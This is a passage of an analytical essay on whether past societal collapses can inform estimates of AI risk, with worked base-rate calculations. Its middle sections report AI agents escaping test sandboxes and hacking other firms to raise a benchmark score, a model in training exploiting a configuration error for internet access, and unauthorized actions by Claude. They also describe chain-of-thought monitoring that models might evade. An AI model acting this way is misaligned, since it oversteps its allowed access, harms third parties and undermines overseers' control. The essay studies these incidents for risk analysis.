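2. People correct mistakes by creating knowledge, and to do that they must be free to criticise the ideas they inherited.
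3. The islanders lived in a *static society*, one whose customs suppress criticism so thoroughly that each generation repeats the last.
4. Modern societies are *dynamic*. Since the Enlightenment they have kept up a tradition of criticism and created knowledge rapidly.
5. The islanders therefore failed for lack of something that modern societies have, and their failure is no warning to us.

Deutsch mocks explanations that blame poor management of resources, since by the same reasoning Julius Caesar, who was stabbed, died of imprudent iron management. He sees no more reason to draw lessons from the Easter Islanders' forestry than to blame their ignorance of medicine for the difficulty of curing cancer. With a sextant, he says, they could have explored the ocean and brought back seeds and ideas. Britain has also lost most of its forest, yet by his figures it supports at least three times as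 many people per square mile as Easter Island did at its peak.

If he is right, optimists do have a good reason to start their lists of self-made dangers with the industrial era. Only dynamic societies would belong in the reference class, so Easter Island would be as irrelevant as Carthage, though for a different reason.

The weak point is the third step, where Deutsch infers that the society was static from statues that all look alike and from a supposed burst of carving just before the end. Later evidence suggests that building slowed from the mid-1500s. The islanders also covered their fields with stones, probably turned to coastal groundwater in a drought, and took up a new religious cult. The Norse in Greenland doubled the share of their diet that came from the sea. Deutsch mentions the stone-covered fields but calls such methods rules of thumb, from which nobody can draw general conclusions.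 That distinction is fair, because a farmer who knows only that stones help can't work out what to do when they stop helping, while a soil chemist might.

This leaves a more modest version of his argument, that the old societies could innovate but couldn't understand their hazards the way a scientific society can. That is a good argument about soil, but less clearly a good one about AI, because engineers can't yet explain much of what their own systems do.

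Deutsch also claims that every society before the modern West was either static or soon destroyed. Capitalism Magazine's *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (2026), an opinion piece that follows Deutsch, argues that ideas matter more than geography because Iceland thrived in a worse place than Easter Island. But Deutsch's claim implies that medieval Iceland was static, so it can't show that dynamic societies survive. Iceland was also within reach of ships from Norway, unlike Easter Island. On his view, the only long-lived dynamic society is a few centuries old, which is very little experience to base a forecast on.

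### Knowledge that comes too late

Deutsch himself doesn't claim that modern societies are safe. Deutsch (2005) told a conference in Oxford that human survival depends on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". He added that most civilisations are gone and that ours could follow. When he says that problems are soluble, he means that the laws of physics don't rule out a solution, not that somebody will find it in time.

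He also told his audience that no precaution can prevent a disaster nobody foresees, so people should get better at putting things right afterwards. That advice is sensible for a hazard that leaves people able to act, but it is little help if the disaster is losing control to a system that then prevents repairs.

New knowledge can also create the danger. Ronald Wright's progress trap, introduced earlier with mammoth hunting, extends to weapons. In the BMJ's summary, the ability to make a big bang is progress until somebody can make one large enough to destroy the planet. Deutsch would not dispute this. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes Deutsch's motto, which ends with the claim that solutions create new problems to solve in turn. Wright and Deutsch differ over whether solutions will keep up with the problems.

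The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gives a reason to think they might not. His 1988 book, as Butterick explains in *The collapse of complex societies*, argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, and that each addition costs more and achieves less than the last. Eventually a society spends so much on maintaining itself that it can't absorb a shock. Research doesn't easily solve this problem, because it also takes a growing share of income, and because better software can make an army or a court system cheaper to run but can't replace it.

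AI could change that by greatly reducing the effort that research takes. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that a mathematician used a research version of Anthropic's Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that two groups said they had checked the proof formally. If such systems can also speed up research on controlling AI, then AI, unlike soil erosion, would help people remedy the hazard it creates.

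However, Exame also reports that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are both better at science than any released system and harder to control in internal tests. This comes from employees who spoke to the news site Axios, and outsiders can't check it. If it is accurate, developers are learning how to build AI faster than they are learning how to control it. Progress in mathematics doesn't guarantee equal progress in control, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but there is no equivalent check that a model will behave well in an untested situation.

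Some readers of Deutsch's book disagree about how reassuring it is. One complained that its argument would still hold if half the world died tomorrow, provided the survivors could read instructions. Another called this a gross misreading. The complaint is unfair to Deutsch's values, but a society can keep its capacity for progress and still suffer a disaster that any forecaster would want to count.

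### A hazard that can act

AI agents can look for ways around the controls placed on them, whereas soil doesn't look for a way around a farmer's terrace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the sealed system in which the company was testing them, got onto the internet and hacked other firms, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

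Deutsch told Walker that a truly general AI would be a person, and that a creative mind can't be obedient. He thought the most plausible disaster was a slave revolt by AIs that people had denied their rights. Pinker replied that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence, so a very capable machine might never want freedom. He would rather build AI as a tool.

Neither view fully fits the July incident. According to Axios, the agents were pursuing a high score by means that nobody had authorised, not rebelling. A capable system can break out of confinement when that helps with its task, even if Pinker is right that such a system needn't want freedom.

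Deutsch also doubted that AI could improve itself at runaway speed, because better hardware requires experiments, and experiments take time however fast a machine thinks. This does limit some kinds of progress, but the July agents didn't need new hardware to do harm.

Pre-industrial hazards such as the loss of soil nutrients could be hard to see, but they did not deceive anyone. Developers can monitor an AI model by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their chain of thought. Developers therefore have to ask whether their monitoring methods still work on a system that might learn to evade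 them.

The closest parallel to this in the three stories is the Polynesian rat, which the settlers brought to Rapa Nui but could not remove. An AI system that copied itself beyond its developers' control would be similar in that respect. However, rats don't plan, and eating palm nuts didn't require them to be more intelligent than the Rapanui.

### How quickly things end

Some forecasters use old collapses to estimate how quickly societies fail rather than how likely they are to fail. One forum post, which its writer calls a very rough sketch, does this for a list of empires. For each empire, the writer looked up the last period in which it flourished and the earliest and latest dates that might count as its end, which give a shortest and a longest plausible length for the decline. Rapid falls were clearly the exception, although declines seemed to get faster in more recent history. The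 writer concludes that collapses with human causes usually take years, decades or centuries.

The same post also estimates how long extinctions took. Its estimates for the five largest mass extinctions range from about 1,000 years to 30 million years, and the Neanderthals took 17,000 to 24,000 years to disappear after their population peaked. The writer infers from all the post's figures that people should expect an existential catastrophe to be slow unless they have very strong evidence that it would be fast.

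Several commenters objected that modern technologies belong in a different class. The Romans could not destroy a city in an instant, as people have been able to since 1945. One commenter added that humans are good at adapting, so a slow collapse probably wouldn't kill everyone. Disasters that could are therefore likely to be fast, even if most disasters are slow. Another suggested comparing AI with coups, which tend to be quick. The writer had already said that the argument was most likely to be wrong in its choice of reference class.

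Another commenter argued that fast catastrophes deserve more attention than slow ones, even if both are equally likely, because people would have centuries to reverse a gradual decline. This may be a good reason to focus on fast catastrophes, but it doesn't make them more likely.

The Maya and Norse societies collapsed slowly. Maya kings stopped erecting dated monuments over about two centuries, and the Norse Eastern Settlement emptied over roughly seventy years. The fastest collapse among the three societies happened on Rapa Nui in the 1860s, but slave raiders and smallpox caused it, and the islanders had created neither hazard.

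The post's figures also don't measure how long people would have to respond. The post gives a length of 1,000 to 71,000 years for the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, but an asteroid helped cause it, and many of the victims may have died at once. In Brander and Taylor's simulation, the forest shrinks for about nine centuries before the population does, and the islanders' best chance to act comes while they are still thriving. People could lose control of AI quickly even if the consequences unfolded slowly, so a long decline would not show that they could still reverse it.

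OpenAI's rules for its staff suggest how quickly people may have to respond to an AI failure. Fortune reports that the company's monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run, so an hour could pass before anyone stops it. By November the company could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on its safety policy. Most of the delay would then come from people noticing the problem and deciding what to do. In Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island, by contrast, the islanders had a generation to notice the loss of a twentieth of their forest.

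### Recovery without neighbours

Northern Maya cities outlasted the southern ones, and Iceland outlasted Norse Greenland. People in a failed society could often leave for another one, and their knowledge could survive there.

A Happier World, a video channel, gives larger examples in a script that draws on a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population took two centuries to recover. Hiroshima returned to its earlier population within a decade of the atomic bomb, though a city recovers much more easily when the rest of its country survives. Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its earlier population. No known collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's people.

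The script then describes a hypothetical disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity. That would leave some 80 million people, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but with books, tools and buildings that nobody had then. The channel expects the survivors to rebuild industry eventually, though it might take centuries and would be much harder if earlier generations had burned all the easily reached coal.

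Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on the channel's post, he says a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or be unrecoverable, but nobody can rule out either. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's.

Local collapses are poor evidence on this question, because after a global collapse nobody outside would be left to take in refugees or send help. Tainter goes too far when he says, in the passage Butterick quotes, that individual nations can no longer collapse by themselves. The Somali state fell three years after his book came out, and the rest of the world carried on. But an AI disaster could spread through the networks that connect countries, and distance would then not protect anyone the way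 it protected Iceland from Greenland's troubles.

The reassuring examples also involve dangers that ended. The plague passed and the bomb went off once, so the survivors could start rebuilding. But if AI systems took control and kept it, many people might survive without ever being free to recover. Belfield's question about who governs afterwards would then be more relevant than the number of survivors.

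### Who saw it coming?

In a passage reposted by doclalor in *Easter Island a Metaphor for Environmental Damage to Our Planet*, Diamond says he has often wondered what the Easter Islander who cut down the last palm said while doing it. He assumes the consequences would have been obvious, but if rats did much of the damage, there may never have been a moment when someone knowingly cut down the last palm.

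There is little evidence either way on whether any of the three societies foresaw its danger. The Greenlanders left no account of what they feared, and Maya kings used their monuments to record wars and marriages, so warnings may have gone unrecorded. The successes Diamond describes show that people without modern science could recognise such a danger, since the Tikopians killed their pigs and Japan's rulers restricted logging.

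AI developers are in a very different position. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

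This request is more cautious than some headlines suggested. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes it as a call to slow down, but the words it quotes are about developing tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which people can support without wanting a slowdown yet.

The signers were also a small minority. thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passes on a count from the evening of publication:

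| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough, because the person who made the count searched the statement's website for each company's name and took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many employees who didn't sign may agree with the statement, or may never have considered the question. Even so, archaeologists have found no evidence of a comparable appeal by Easter Island's statue carvers.

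### Pauses without a binding rule

The warnings had some effect. In August OpenAI took a two-week pause from part of its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also moved resources to safety work, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by 1 September Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments while it added live monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its models.

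On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days. Training had resumed by 24 October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's November policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out protections for each stage from research to public release, according to IT之家. Frontier training environments no longer connect to the live internet.

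The old societies could rarely learn from error this way. A family that exhausted a field might wait decades to see the result, but OpenAI discovered its mistake and changed its procedures within weeks. Still, trial and error works only as long as every accident is small enough to survive, and what the company learned in July was not enough to stop a model from getting past its barriers again only two months after it disclosed the first escape.

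AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. On 16 November OpenAI made agreements for four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its systems from inside the company, and said that this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors the same access as employees, which they did not get.

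The latest delay did not follow an accident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Anthropic is moving more than a hundred employees to safety and related work, while smaller research projects continue. Hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

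Amodei also says that only a law can make every company comply. He wants the United States to require risk assessments before each new training run and to let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. These are still only proposals. Every pause described here was voluntary, and the company could end it at any time. OpenAI continued to release new models in November.

Axios compares the companies' position to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. The dilemma alone doesn't explain why some companies have paused. OpenAI paused while preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its own share sale. A hacking scandal hurts the company that causes it, so each developer has some reason of its own to be careful. But the announced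 pauses have lasted between eleven days and about six weeks, and it is unclear whether any company would give up a year's lead.

Warnings about AI without binding restraint make the old cases less comparable to it at the first two stages of Diamond's account of failure, but more comparable at the third. AI developers have foreseen a problem and noticed signs of it, so they have passed the stages at which an unsuspecting society would fail. They could still fail at the third, where people see a problem but leave it alone because some of them gain by doing so.

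The less the Easter Islanders understood what was happening to their forest, the less we can learn from them about that stage, when people know the risk and carry on. The Maya kings are a better guide, since a ruler could hardly have missed the damage done by constant war. A king who made peace alone left himself open to attack by his neighbours, and Tainter makes the same argument about a modern country that slows its own growth.

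Tokugawa Japan enforced its limits on logging with guards who inspected timber on the roads. A modern government could inspect the AI companies within its borders in much the same way. No such authority exists over all countries, so managing AI internationally looks more like the problem in the Maya lowlands, where no one had authority over all the kings.

### The mechanisms that still apply

The problem of competition over a shared good applies to AI with little change. Nobody owns the world's safety, and a company that protects it at its own expense shares the benefit with its rivals. Ostrom's conditions for overcoming this problem are partly met. There are few leading developers, and outside assessors could make rules easier to enforce, but the companies don't fully agree on the danger and have limited reason to trust one another.

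The progress trap also applies to AI. Companies and governments could come to rely on AI as the Norse relied on the seal hunt, until switching off an unsafe system would itself do serious damage. This is still a prediction, but it could happen without anyone being ignorant or careless.

Creeping normality is a weaker match. AI improves quickly and its developers test it constantly, so they are unlikely to miss the change the way an islander might have missed a forest thinning. They could still get used to accidents. The escape in July shocked even Altman, who said he felt it "viscerally", but a tenth escape might not shock him.

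The overshoot in Brander and Taylor's equations hardly applies to AI, because nothing in AI development corresponds closely to births or the regrowth of a forest. The general idea that a correction can come too late does apply, but the model's numbers can't be used to estimate when that would happen with AI.

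## How far should these cases move an estimate of AI risk?

Without a defensible failure rate for past societies, a forecaster who still uses them has to decide how much weight to give each one relative to her other evidence. Freitas-Groff's 2023 exercise is the fullest early attempt to derive odds for AI risk from history.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

His reference classes give a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, depending on how a forecaster interprets and combines them. The average also depends on the method used. The arithmetic mean, which a few high estimates can dominate, is about 4 per cent, while the geometric mean is about 0.03 per cent. His range for the chance of AI control over the resources people now use is much higher, at 5 to 60 per cent.

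The highest extinction estimate comes from what humans did to other animals. About 67 per cent of the genera of large animals (a genus is a group of closely related species) died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans belong to one of four genera of great apes, and apparently none of the others caused extinctions. Averaged over all four, the rate falls to 17 per cent, and over all 72 genera of primates it falls to 0.9 per cent. All three figures use the same extinction record and differ only in the choice of reference class.

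None of his estimates uses a past societal collapse. He comes closest when he considers the disappearance of indigenous peoples and cites a projection that 90 per cent of minority languages will die out. He leaves this disappearance out because much of it reflects assimilation rather than anything like extinction.

His class of past inventions is the most useful one here, because the method behind it could take in other cases. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. None of them ended that way, but a handful of safe outcomes doesn't show that the risk is zero. He therefore starts from a *Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior*, a standard way of representing ignorance about a rate before looking at any cases. In practice it adds half a failure and half a success to the count:

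estimated rate = (failures + 0.5) / (cases + 1)

With ten cases and no failures, the answer is 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5 per cent. That matches his estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years of a threatening type of invention. When he counts inventions separately instead of by type, his estimate drops to about 0.5 per cent, which implies around ninety inventions. He also works out how high the true rate could be before the record became very unlikely. If each of ten types had carried a 37 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten would have been 1 per cent.

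In the comments on the forum version, Freitas-Groff says that his own final probabilities are all higher than the ones in the report.

No later attempt to estimate AI risk appears to have used collapses either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which needed a probability for its model of economic growth, finds "no historical precedents or even close analogies" and cites experts' guesses, which range from zero to almost 100 per cent. The forum post *things usually end slowly* uses past civilisations as a reference class for how fast empires fall, not for how likely a collapse is. One commenter there asked for a database of declines sorted by cause, so that forecasters could choose a reference class that matches the danger, but such a database would still leave out the societies that coped.

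### Counting deaths instead

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Steinhardt, starts with deaths rather than inventions. Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to find events that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade. He found seventeen, and the eleven since 1500 give a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Events that killed 10 per cent are about a tenth as frequent, at 0.2 per cent a year, which gives roughly a 5 per cent chance of one over 25 years.

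This is a proper rate because he divides by all years, quiet or terrible, so he doesn't need a list of societies that coped. Poor records are a bigger problem, and he suspects they explain much of the apparent surge in catastrophes between 1850 and 1950. Years may also be the wrong unit. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before, so if danger grows with each doubling, we should expect many more catastrophes per decade now. He doesn't see that in his data so far, but would like somebody to check.

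The famous collapses are very small on this scale. Even if 12,000 Rapanui had died in the 1600s, they would have been about 0.002 per cent of a world population of roughly half a billion. The Norse in Greenland numbered 3,000 at most. The Maya lost far more people, but over centuries. Steinhardt's rates therefore don't measure how often small societies ruin themselves, though they do measure something closer to the outcome people fear from AI.

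They also account for only a third of his forecast. He expects AI to add another 10 percentage points to the 5, based on his personal judgement of what AI is like. He grants that no new technology has yet caused a catastrophe by his definition, which should lower the estimate for AI.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that people fail to control a self-created hazard. This outcome has to be broader than human extinction, the outcome Freitas-Groff counts, because no regional collapse would qualify as extinction. She borrows his formula and starts with ten hazards that people managed.

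| What she counts | Failures | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten managed hazards | 0 | 10 | 0.5 ÷ 11 = 4.5% |
| The same, plus three collapses at full weight | 3 | 13 | 3.5 ÷ 14 = 25% |
| The same, plus four societies that coped | 3 | 17 | 3.5 ÷ 18 = 19% |
| Ten managed hazards, plus three collapses at a tenth of a case each | 0.3 | 10.3 | 0.8 ÷ 11.3 = 7.1% |
| The same, with Easter Island managed and the other two as half failures | 0.1 | 10.3 | 0.6 ÷ 11.3 = 5.3% |

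Adding the three collapses at full weight raises the estimate more than fivefold. This weighting assumes that the popular stories are true and that the loss of the palms is as informative about AI as a modern hazard would be. Adding the four successes (Tikopia, Japan, the New Guinea highlands and Iceland) lowers the estimate only a little, because they don't offset the three collapses.

She then drops those four and asks how similar the collapses are to AI. Because they differ in speed, reach and kind of hazard, she counts each as a tenth of a case, so the three together add 0.3 of a failure. The choice of a tenth is a judgment call, and another forecaster could defend a fifth or a fiftieth. Finally, she takes the archaeology into account. She counts Easter Island as managed, since its people probably survived the loss of their forest without a great crash, and splits the other two evenly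 between failure and success.

To see which of her judgements matters more, we can vary them separately:

| | Full weight | A tenth of a case each |
|---|---|---|
| All three societies ruined themselves | 25% | 7.1% |
| Easter Island managed, the other two half failures | 10.7% | 5.3% |

Counting each society as a tenth of a case instead of a full one lowers the estimate by 18 points if the popular stories are true. Correcting the stories lowers it by 14 points at full weight, but by less than 2 at a tenth. The weight matters more than the corrections in both comparisons. At a tenth of a case each, the estimate is 7.1 per cent if all three societies ruined themselves and 4.4 per cent if none did, so archaeological evidence on that question could change it by less than 3 points.

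The odds suggested earlier for the three cases add up to at most 0.8 of a failure, slightly less than the one whole failure she allows. Using them gives 5.1 per cent at the lower weight. This difference matters less than her starting assumption, which looks purely technical. If she had started with one failure and one success instead of half of each, another common way to represent ignorance, the ten managed hazards alone would have given 1 ÷ 12, or 8.3 per cent.

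A failure to manage AI would also not necessarily end in catastrophe. If she thinks it would have a one in five chance of ending in extinction or permanent loss of control, her original 4.5 per cent chance of failure becomes a 0.9 per cent chance of catastrophe. Including the collapses raises the chance of failure to 5.3 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 1.1 per cent.

That shift is tiny compared with existing disagreements. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports the results of a months-long tournament in 2022. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong track records, even though the participants had spent the tournament trying to persuade one another. Language models' estimates are much closer together. Kauk (2026), in *Large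 language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 models, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so the similarity of their estimates is weak evidence that 10 per cent is right.

### Cases chosen because they failed

The worked example uses invented weights, but its worse fault is that the three cases were chosen because they ended in collapse. The formula assumes that cases are chosen without regard to their outcomes.

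If 300 societies faced some hazard, someone looking for three failures will find them whether 60 of the societies failed or only six. But if she draws three societies at random, all three are about 1,700 times as likely to be failures if 60 societies failed as if six did.

One blogger who worries about AI made a similar point in reply to people who argue that AI will be safe because earlier generations feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He said the example shows only that people have been wrong to worry at least once, which everybody already knew. He compared it to the claim that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war and the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, we learn only that Russia is ahead on at least one of them. We would learn slightly more if the speaker had picked one of the hundred at random.

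He then admits that his own side argues the same way. He had liked the story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. People who worry about AI tell this story to warn against calling superintelligence impossible. But it is a single case, chosen because the expert turned out to be wrong, and someone could as easily cite perpetual motion, which experts correctly called impossible.

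A case that pessimists chose because it ended in collapse, such as Easter Island, should get a weight close to zero as evidence of how often such hazards end in collapse, however much it resembles AI. The ten managed hazards should also get almost no weight if an optimist chose them because people managed them. If our forecaster discards both sets, the formula returns the 50 per cent she began with, which reflects only her lack of information.

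Freitas-Groff's list of inventions is better than either set, because he chose them by how threatening they might have looked beforehand. That judgement is still subjective, as he says, and the list could not include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write it.

### Does the outside view end the conversation?

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, objects to people who extend the experimental support for reference classes to AI and then dismiss any argument about how AI works as mere “inside view”. He accepts the experiments behind this “outside view” forecasting. Students who expect to finish an essay ten days early tend to finish one day early, as they did last time, so asking about last time gives a better forecast than asking about their plans.

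Yudkowsky gives two examples of reference classes that lead to opposite forecasts. A commenter called taw put the idea of an intelligence explosion among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by taw's count have never come true. The economist Robin Hanson put it among four great accelerations of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that forecasters who expect things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. Whatever happens, someone will be able to claim afterwards that it fit their class.

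He would allow the outside view to settle a question only when the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and similar forces are at work in all of them. One student's essays, for example, meet both conditions.

Hanson replied that he had kept engaging with other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He sees inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and thinks the important question is how well people have tested the concepts they are using. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end the discussion, but said that he had in one post. Freitas-Groff says that a forecaster should start with a reference class and then adjust for arguments about the case itself.

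This answers the complaint about halting but not the objection about the barrel. Rapa Nui, Norse Greenland and the Maya lowlands differed a good deal, but all three were farming societies that wore down their land over generations, and they resemble each other more than any of them resembles an AI company. By Yudkowsky's test, they offer an analogy, not a reference class. Gates's comparison with cars and seat belts fails the test too. A test this strict would leave AI forecasters with hardly any reference classes, and Yudkowsky accepts that. He prefers to reason about causes, and expects this to give only weak, vague predictions.

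*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Insurers who use different sets of past drivers might disagree about somebody's risk by 20 per cent, which they can tolerate. Forecasters of AI have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but the essay argues that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. It concludes that a government can't justify costly rules with such estimates. A private forecaster doesn't need to meet that standard, since she has to hold some opinion even when the evidence is poor. The essay does accept that past catastrophes can provide qualitative insights.

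### A count, a proof or a list of mechanisms

People may cite Easter Island as one case in a count of collapses, as proof that a society can collapse from a hazard it created, or as a source of mechanisms to look for in AI. Each use must meet different conditions to be sound.

Counting past collapses to get a base rate for AI risk would require an unbiased sample, which nobody has yet compiled, and cases similar enough to AI for the rate to carry over. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the odds of events that could lead to existential catastrophe, one member suggested instead counting the past catastrophes that would have surprised people, to get a base rate for dangers that nobody has listed. The end of Greenland's ivory trade might be one of those surprises.

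One case is enough to prove that something is possible, however it was found, but the case has to be solid. On the odds suggested earlier, and treating the three societies as independent, the chance that at least one of them caused its own collapse is no more than 64 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), even counting the wars between Maya kings as a self-made cause. If only damage to forest and soil counts, the chance is about 40 per cent. Leaded petrol, which poisoned children for decades, is a much better established example of people failing to control a hazard they had made.

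Even solid proof that a society collapsed from a hazard it created would refute only the claim that people *always* manage such dangers. Gates makes a weaker claim, and a forecaster who already puts the chance of failure at 5 per cent would not have to change that estimate.

A regional collapse also can't prove that a permanent, worldwide one is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates collapses that people could recover from, even after a very long time, from those that permanently remove the conditions for recovery. A long disruption isn't enough to show that a loss is permanent without an explanation of why people could never restore what they had. The Norse never rebuilt their settlements in Greenland, but nothing stopped other people from farming there later.

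Of the ways to use these cases, looking for mechanisms depends least on the archaeology. A mechanism has to be real, and AI has to meet the conditions under which it operates, but the mechanism need not have destroyed the society whose history suggested it. The progress trap is therefore useful to a forecaster whether or not dependence on the seal hunt caused the collapse of Norse Greenland.

Steinhardt uses his catastrophes to identify common features as well as to estimate a rate. He finds that most were caused by very large natural events, organisms that copy themselves and adapt, or coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. AI can copy itself, developers can train it on new data quickly, and they could probably train it to coordinate in far larger groups than humans can. People can test these claims about AI. But he might have found the same features in many things that did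 no harm, so anyone compiling such a list should also check it against cases that turned out well.

A list drawn from history will also miss anything that has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) uses the term *Lucretius problem* for inferring future risks only from past experience, and proposes systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios. Studying the three societies would not have suggested a hazard that hides its intentions from the people monitoring it.

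Mechanisms can change a forecast even though they don't provide a rate. Freitas-Groff suggests that forecasters take a prior from reference classes and multiply its odds according to how strong they find each further argument. A chance of 4.5 per cent is odds of 1 to 21. If a forecaster judges that competition between AI developers doubles those odds, she gets 2 to 21, or 8.7 per cent. That is a bigger change than she got from counting each of the three collapses as a tenth of a case. But carmakers competed too, and people still managed the hazard from cars, so her ten cases may already include some of the effect of competition. She should raise the odds only to the extent that competition is fiercer, or harder to restrain, in AI than it was in those cases.
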